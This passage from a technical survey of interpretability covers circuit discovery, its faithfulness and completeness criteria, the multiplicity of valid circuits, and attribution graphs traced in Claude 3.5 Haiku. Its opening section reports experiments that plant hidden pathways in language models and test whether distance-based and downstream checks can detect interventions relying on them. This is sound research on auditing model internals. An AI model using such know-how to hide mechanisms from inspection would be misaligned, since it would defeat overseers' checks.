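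Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can at least serve as a warning that an intervention's success is false. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successes were false, meaning that they depended on a hidden pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the false successes, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

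Liu and Chen's check further downstream worked better. They forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified false successes well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When they trained it on models with the more visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task came mostly through them.

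How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject–verb task, but only with a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the genuine direction.

Parasite features can escape such checks altogether. If we change the map in the gender example to (g, n − g), swapping the gender of "the man" gives the state (1, 1), which is the natural state for "the women". Its distance from natural activations is therefore zero, and every later neuron stays within its usual range. The map still gets the verb wrong for the unaltered input "the woman", but a false carry step that landed on natural states would avoid even that mistake.

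## Circuits: which parts are enough, and how many answers there are

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its steps inside the network. In circuit analysis, researchers usually start by finding a circuit, a small set of parts that can produce the behaviour, and then work out what each part does. They don't have to commit to any steps beforehand, so they are less likely to find an algorithm just because they were looking for it. But they still have to decide which parts to keep and how to interpret them, and many answers can pass the usual tests.

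### From a behaviour to a circuit

Researchers begin by treating the model as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them. An edge links two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the running total. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, some inputs that produce it, and a measure of success.
2. Choose a comparison input for each of them, as similar as possible but without the information that determines the answer.
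3. Replace the activations of one part, or the signal along one edge, with the values from the comparison input, and measure how much the output changes.
4. Keep the parts that matter most, ablate everything else, and check that the model can still do the task.
5. Work out what each remaining part computes.

For "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the comparison input could be "Anna and Omar found a mango. Lucy gave it to". No name repeats in the comparison input, so there is no single right answer, but a name should still come next. Parts of the model that only signal "a name comes next" do much the same on both inputs, so they seem unimportant. The resulting circuit explains which name the model writes, but not why it writes a name at all.

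ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from the output and removes an edge if doing so changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold the researcher chooses. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that moving this threshold one step up or down changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two or three.

Testing every edge is slow, so other methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. Ablation changes the activation much more, so the estimate can be poor. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in five small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The correlation was negative in three of them and 0.585 in the best. Averaging the gradient over 32 points between the original value and its replacement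 raised the correlation above 0.9995 in all five.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three criteria for a circuit. To see what each one does, suppose a network contains both of the toy XOR networks side by side and adds their outputs:

output = h₁ − 2h₂ + g₁ + g₂

On the four inputs this gives 0, 2, 2, 0, and we count anything above 0.5 as 1. The network computes XOR twice, once from (a OR b) and (a AND b), and once from (a AND NOT b) and (b AND NOT a).

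*Circuit faithfulness* means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. This criterion rules out sets of parts that could not produce the behaviour together. It is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because it concerns only outputs.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain every part the model uses for the task, so it rules out explanations that ignore a second route to the same behaviour. We can test it by ablating the circuit and running the rest of the model. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is missing something.

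*Minimality* requires the circuit to contain no irrelevant parts. Without this requirement, the whole model would count as a circuit, since it is trivially faithful and complete.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the first two criteria on a common scale:

score = (performance − performance with everything ablated) / (full performance − performance with everything ablated)

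Faithfulness is this score for the circuit alone, and completeness is the score for what remains after we ablate the circuit. A perfect circuit gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If we ablate by setting neurons to zero, 6 of the 16 possible sets of neurons in the double XOR network are perfectly faithful:

| Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Completeness (0 is best) |
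|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| g₁, g₂ | 1 | 1 |
| h₁, h₂, g₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| h₁, h₂, g₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| h₂, g₁, g₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1 | 0 |

Only the full set passes both tests. But if we shrink it by removing neurons whose loss does no harm, we can remove g₁ and then g₂, which leaves an incomplete circuit. Searching for the smallest circuit that works therefore conflicts with completeness whenever a network does the same job twice.

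None of the three criteria concerns what the parts compute, so a circuit can satisfy all of them even if researchers assign the wrong steps to its parts.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of the paper's indirect-object sentences. The researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. According to their account, the model finds all the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the name that is left. Three classes do most of this:

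- *Duplicate token heads* detect, at the second "Kristi", that the name has already occurred.
- *S-inhibition heads* use this information at the end of the text to turn the next class of heads away from "Kristi".
- *Name mover heads* attend to "Juana" and copy it to the output.

The researchers found these heads by *path patching*, which replaces a head's signal only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that act directly on the output and found three name movers in layers 9 and 10. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and worked backwards through the model in the same way.

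They also tested whether the name movers copy names. They took the model's early representation of a name and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This measurement is independent in the sense discussed earlier, because it doesn't use the model's answers on the task.

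Other parts of the account are weaker. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), make the model less likely to give the right name, and the researchers could only guess why. The researchers also left the blocks of neurons running throughout. The model could still do the task when they removed any single block except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves. They also report that the circuit fails their most demanding tests.

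### Parts that take over after ablation

When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy the right name. These *backup name mover heads* normally do little of this copying. Because of such *self-repair*, an important part can look unimportant when it is ablated, since a backup takes over. The backup also looks unimportant as long as the main part is working.

Even without self-repair, removing parts one at a time can mislead. In the double XOR network, h₂ is the only neuron whose removal alone causes an error. Once h₁ and h₂ are both gone, however, removing g₁ or g₂ also causes an error. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by ranking heads by their effect when other heads are already missing. A ranking's score is the chance that it places a backup head above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by ablating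 them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. The conditional ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

### Every explanation of a small network

In real models, researchers usually report one circuit and cannot check how many others would pass. Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR.

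The researchers first ran every possible circuit by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed every way to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR. A neuron qualifies as a gate if some cut-off on its activation separates the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations on average and 45,543 in total, counting interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same.

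They then searched in the other direction, starting from two of the 56 formulas for XOR. They mapped the steps of each formula to neurons in every way they could and kept the mappings with an IIA of 100%. Both formulas had such mappings, and 159 across the two were minimal, meaning that no other perfect mapping covers the same activations and more.

Some of these interpretations come from the choice of cut-off. In the sum network, the neuron h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it a OR b, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it a AND b. The same thing happens in a second XOR network, where the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One neuron is "not both" with a cut-off at −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off at 0.321, and each reading appears in half of the interpretations.

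Other interpretations in that list differ only in the output gate. For example, four of them agree on every earlier neuron and differ only in what the output gate would do if the two neurons feeding it had equal values, but those neurons always have opposite values. If we ignore the output gate, the 24 interpretations reduce to 10.

The researchers repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the median number of explanations per network, leaving out networks where a search found none.

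| Neurons per hidden layer | Interpretations of circuits | Minimal mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The figures for circuits are lower bounds, because the researchers considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decrease was significant up to four gates but not beyond. Training on noisy inputs lowered the number of circuits, raised the total number of interpretations and made no significant difference to the mappings.

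Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network exhaustively, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have ten neurons in total. Each of these, combined with the intact earlier layers, gives a different circuit for the whole classifier.

### Which explanations conflict

Having several explanations is often harmless. "The model adds the numbers" and "the model adds the digits and carries" may describe one process at two levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

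This definition still includes explanations that could both be true. In the double XOR network, one explanation could be that h₁ and h₂ compute the answer, and another that g₁ and g₂ do. Both are right, because the network computes the answer twice. They conflict only if each is presented as complete, and a test of completeness would show that neither is.

A single neuron can also support both readings. If its activation differs depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1, we can recover both "not both" and "neither" from it. The disagreement is then about which distinction later neurons use. To help settle this, we can use an interchange intervention: run the network on an input with no 1s, but swap in the neuron's value from an input with one 1. "Not both" is true of each input, so if later neurons use only that distinction, the output should stay the same.

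The search for interpretations included no such interventions, so many of the 45,543 it found might fail them. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they have passed interchange interventions.

### Circuits in language models

Results from a network with six hidden neurons may not hold for a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Nobody can count every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit after finding the first.

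Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by penalizing the reuse of edges. They found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, that each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two share only 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges that occur in either. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

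Chen and colleagues explain this with a counting argument, much like the one for free steps. The model's preference between two names is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. There are so many subsets of edges that some with little overlap must have nearly the same sum, and small differences don't change the answer. They conclude that a circuit is only one of many valid mechanisms. They argue that backup heads can't explain the multiple circuits, because backup heads become active only after ablation, whereas these circuits are active in normal operation.

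However, some of the paper's results suggest that the circuits are less independent than their small overlap implies. Removing A from the full model leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. In the double XOR network, by contrast, either pair of neurons keeps working after we remove the other. Perhaps both circuits rely heavily on the edges they share, or perhaps the other remaining edges interfere with B. The first explanation fits another result in the paper, that the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate by themselves.

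Three of those edges were 86.7% accurate on their own. They form a path from the input through the first block of neurons and head 10.7 to the output. If both papers number the heads the same way, head 10.7 is one of the two heads that work against the right name in the 2022 account. It may help here by suppressing the wrong name when nothing else is running, but the experiment doesn't establish this. In any case, a head's success in isolation is weak evidence of what it contributes in the intact model.

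Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without these three edges, and none exceeded 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they split the sentences by name order, they found, for each order, accurate circuits without any of the three edges. The model may therefore treat the two kinds of sentence differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods cannot reveal such a difference, because they assume that one mechanism handles every example and always return one circuit.

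Bayat Makou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about circuits that look dissimilar. In their copying task, a sequence such as "A B C D" appears in the text, "A B C" appears again later, and the model should continue with "D". They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average only 38% of their edges when their words had similar frequencies, and 37% when the frequencies differed.

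ACDC found different circuits for common and rare words, but edges it had selected for only one group of words helped with the other groups almost as much. In the four larger models, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the same computation handles all the words, and that ACDC selects somewhat different edges on each run. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six transformers where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different parts.

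Much of the variety in language-model circuits may therefore be harmless and reflect the fact that one mechanism contains many sufficient sets of edges. Even so, finding one of these sets is poor evidence that the model uses exactly those edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

Whether a circuit passes also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

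- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which positions in the text to change
- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore a disrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The 2022 indirect-object study specified its circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. In a node-level test, a retained node can send its signal along any edge, including edges that the circuit explanation leaves out. In copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, keeping all the outgoing edges of retained nodes raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

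The replacement value can matter just as much. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a circuit by replacing the values on all edges outside it with values from a comparison input. With average values instead, circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function scored 0 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. On the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with the same threshold for both kinds of replacement, and it kept about 353 edges with comparison values and 2,195 with zeros.

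Part of this difference is expected, because averages and comparison values preserve what the inputs have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Zeros remove that information too, so the circuit has to supply it. Miller and colleagues point out that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. A score of 0 under one method and a high score under another may therefore both be correct, since they measure performance on different tasks.

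The choice of replacement value doesn't always affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and learn to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each problem. Such agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a particular replacement value.

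A circuit that passes mean ablation, which sets the activations outside the circuit to their average values, may still fail a stricter test such as causal scrubbing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. It reports early results in which even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

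### Testing a circuit against chance

A circuit's high score means little if many other sets of edges would do as well. We can test this with the null hypothesis that the circuit is no better than a random set of edges of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit that was no better than a random set would have about a 1 in 101 chance of doing so.

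This test is easy to pass because random edges often fail to connect the input to the output. Passing it is evidence that the search found something useful, but a very different circuit could also pass. The same paper cites Shi and colleagues (2024) among its evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency (the circuit can do the task alone) and necessity (the model cannot do the task without the circuit).

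*Circuit Condensation* applies several such tests to circuits from models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. On the indirect-object task, removing the circuit reduced median accuracy to 52%, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The circuit as a whole was clearly necessary, but only 15% of its edges mattered individually. In seven cases the circuit was small enough to check every subset, and in five of those a smaller subset was also faithful.

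A circuit may also be necessary for a task without telling us much about that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and whether they differ between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole heads and blocks were consistent across examples, and removing the recurring parts did more damage than removing random parts of the same size. But unrelated tasks had largely the same circuits, made up mostly of the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons did differ between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

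### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They also consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict and control the model, even if it isn't identifiable. Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view to defend distributed alignment search in their reply about disconnected and dormant directions.

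This is right for some purposes. If an engineer can reliably correct a model's mistakes by changing one set of parts, it may not matter that another set would have worked too. But two circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one. Given the input (2, 0), the double XOR network outputs 2, as do g₁ and g₂ alone, but h₁ and h₂ alone output 0. The two circuits may also be a poor basis for control, because disabling h₁ and h₂ would not stop the network from computing XOR.

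The paper compares competing circuits with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison is only partly apt, because rival circuits and mappings often make different predictions about new inputs or untried interventions. In those cases, further tests can eliminate some of them.

One could also choose the simplest explanation, but in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more node than a different explanation. They suggest adopting more of the full theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify on causal grounds anything it leaves out. An explanation of the double XOR network that mentioned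 only h₁ and h₂ would then fail, because g₁ and g₂ also affect the output.

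## Traced steps in large language models: attribution graphs

When a circuit is made of attention heads and neurons, researchers still have to work out what each part does. *Attribution graphs* start from parts that are easier to label, and show how strongly each one contributes to the others as a model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, developed at Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024.

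Researchers can use attribution graphs to find steps they didn't expect, because they don't have to propose an algorithm first. But the graph describes a more readable substitute for the model, and people choose how to simplify and label the graph.

### Replacing neurons with features

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. To get parts with clearer meanings, researchers train a second network whose units, called *features*, are mostly inactive on any given input.

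A *transcoder* is a network of this kind that learns to produce the same output as one of the model's blocks of neurons when given the same input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts it with the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model. Because a transcoder replaces the block's computation, researchers can trace the effect of one feature on another through it.

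Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and every later one. If x_ℓ is the running total at layer ℓ, then:

- feature activations: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
- imitated output of the block: ŷ_ℓ = the sum of D_k→ℓ a_k over all layers k up to ℓ

E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

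The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

Replacing all the blocks of neurons with the features gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

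### From a prompt to a graph

To explain the answer to a particular prompt, the researchers need a closer match. They build a *local replacement model* for that prompt by making three changes:

1. They add an *error term* for each token and layer, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the imitation.
2. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, at their values from the original run.
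3. They do the same for the denominators in normalisation, an operation that rescales the running total before a layer reads it.

The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The only non-linear operation left is each feature's own threshold, so the value that reaches the threshold is a simple sum of contributions:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

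The weight combines every linear route from s to t, whether directly through the running total or through attention heads. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale the weights of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains, though they call these thresholds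 arbitrary. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

The table shows how different thresholds change the graph for one acronym prompt. *Completeness* is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph accounts for. Error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
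| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers manually label a feature by reading texts in which it is active and checking which words it promotes, then group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, for example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers group the three into one supernode.

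### The Texas step

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the correct answer is consistent with either.

In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote a group labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then tested these connections in Haiku itself by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". The model named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and gave words that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

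The main test used a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which had "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" ones. Suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also changed the answer, although places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

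If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have changed its answer, so the swap is evidence against that explanation. However, it mainly tests the second half of the chain, from state to capital. Any model that knows the capital of California might answer "Sacramento" when someone forces its California features on, whether or not it normally gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas. The evidence for the first half, from Dallas to Texas, comes from the experiments that suppressed "Dallas".

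The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut, a bypass in the sense used earlier. Their experiments show that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on it.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes, which together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" and then "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and then "the sum ends in 5".

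Addition needs an intermediate step for much the same reason as XOR does. A feature that receives one contribution from each number can't detect "the sum is 5" directly, because if it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This argument doesn't show what the intermediate step is.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened while the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the original sum but added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The results are better evidence for two partly separate routes than for any exact account of how the model handled the digits.

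The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than another test on 36 + 59, because the feature's label came from ordinary addition and still predicted the effect of the replacement in a citation.

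When asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match its method. The graph is incomplete and cannot rule out a carry hidden in the error terms, but only the two-route account has been tested with interventions, and it passed.

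### What the researchers can still choose

The exact match between the local model and the original is no evidence for the graph. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the match is exact because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder misses. If every feature were switched off, the error terms would supply the entire output of each block and the match would still be exact. They play the same role as r(x) in the general argument about free steps, where r(x) made up the difference between an arbitrary step and the output.

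How much an attribution graph explains depends on how much of the influence comes from error terms. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, completeness was 0.80, and they could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt. With transcoders that each covered only one layer, completeness was 0.78, but the traceable share fell to 37%. The results are much worse on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the inputs to the features behind the model's refusal.

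Researchers also choose which part of the graph to present. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the highlighted parts are enough to produce the answer, because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about maths. The parts presented can fall well short of being enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in earlier work by Marks and colleagues on circuits made of features, the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

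No automatic grouping method covered all the cases in *Circuit Tracing*. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. However, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

Labels can be wrong even when they look obvious. For addition, the researchers could plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels they had chosen based on ordinary texts. For example, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, which is easy to do because every sum of the first kind also ends in 5. They expect worse problems with subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

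Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a supernode to make its test succeed. This is an important difference from Putnam, who grouped the states of his rock after seeing the whole run.

These tests still leave researchers some freedom. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Also, if the graph has an edge from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second, because the experiment keeps attention fixed and uses the same linear weights as the graph. Effects further along the chain are more informative, so the fall in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may be less informative than the change in the model's answer.

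Attribution graphs leave a different gap because they treat attention patterns as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came just after "Aunt". In multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly doesn't show how the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues say that such gaps make many of their graphs essentially useless. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced a version of these graphs from the OpenMOSS group that also traces how attention patterns form.

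### When the substitute works differently from the model

A replacement model could reproduce all the activations it was trained on and still compute them differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two models' mechanisms *mechanistic faithfulness*, and they measured it in several ways.

On 20 prompts, the researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the 18-layer model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. They also made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew in later layers. Larger transcoders imitated the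 activations better but seemed slightly less faithful on this test.

A small made-up network shows how imitation and mechanism can come apart. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and computes whether all three are 1:

- first layer: m = max(0, a + b − 1)
- second layer: output = max(0, m + c − 1)

The network first computes a AND b, then combines the result with c. A cross-layer transcoder could copy it with one feature for each layer. But it could also use two features that both read the original inputs:

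- F = max(0, a + b + c − 2), which adds 1 to both m and the output
- G = max(0, a + b − c − 1), which adds 1 to m only

These features reproduce both layers exactly on all eight inputs, so there are no error terms. When all three inputs are 1, only F is active, whereas the faithful copy has two active features. On every other input, the two copies have the same number of active features. Training that penalises active features will therefore favour the unfaithful copy. Its graph goes directly from the inputs to F and then to the output, without the step a AND b.

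Intervening on m exposes the difference. If we set m to 0 when all the inputs are 1, the original network's output falls to 0, but the unfaithful copy's output stays at 1 because F writes directly to the output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism. The transcoders rewrote circuits with several steps as sums of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but obscured its computation. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in succession, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The researchers consider the shorter path easier to understand but accept that it may be unfaithful.

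This failure removes steps, so it gives us no reason to think the Texas step was invented. But it casts some doubt on the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could be a longer chain that the transcoder has collapsed.

It also limits what we can conclude from a close match in outputs, because the unfaithful copy above matches its original on every input and still lacks a step that the original has. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. (Anthropic's 50% is not comparable, because it came from varied texts and excluded easy tokens.) The paper takes this match to rule out poor decomposition as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, but the replacement could still lack steps that the original has.

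Testing on unusual inputs would catch some of these failures. Lange, a critic of cross-layer transcoders, notes that it would miss others, because two different methods of multiplication can both give the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such substitutes among the field's open problems.

### How often the method gives insight

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample that covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even on those prompts. The Dallas result is therefore evidence that Haiku sometimes uses an intermediate state, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

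Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public, but they have tried the method on other models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions. Separately, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied the method to a task that researchers had already analysed in GPT-2, in which the model must produce a number greater than an earlier one. Goodfire found that the method recovered interesting structure with little guidance, but saw hints that it may divide up the computation differently from other approaches.

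The best argument for attribution graphs is that their results can contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise rhymes at the end of a line, but they found features for candidate words such as "rabbit" already active before the line began. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss the features when it does.

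Later work has made this claim easier to test. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) based their study of rhyme planning on two conditions that could fail: the model must represent the future word before writing it, and that representation must affect whether the word appears.

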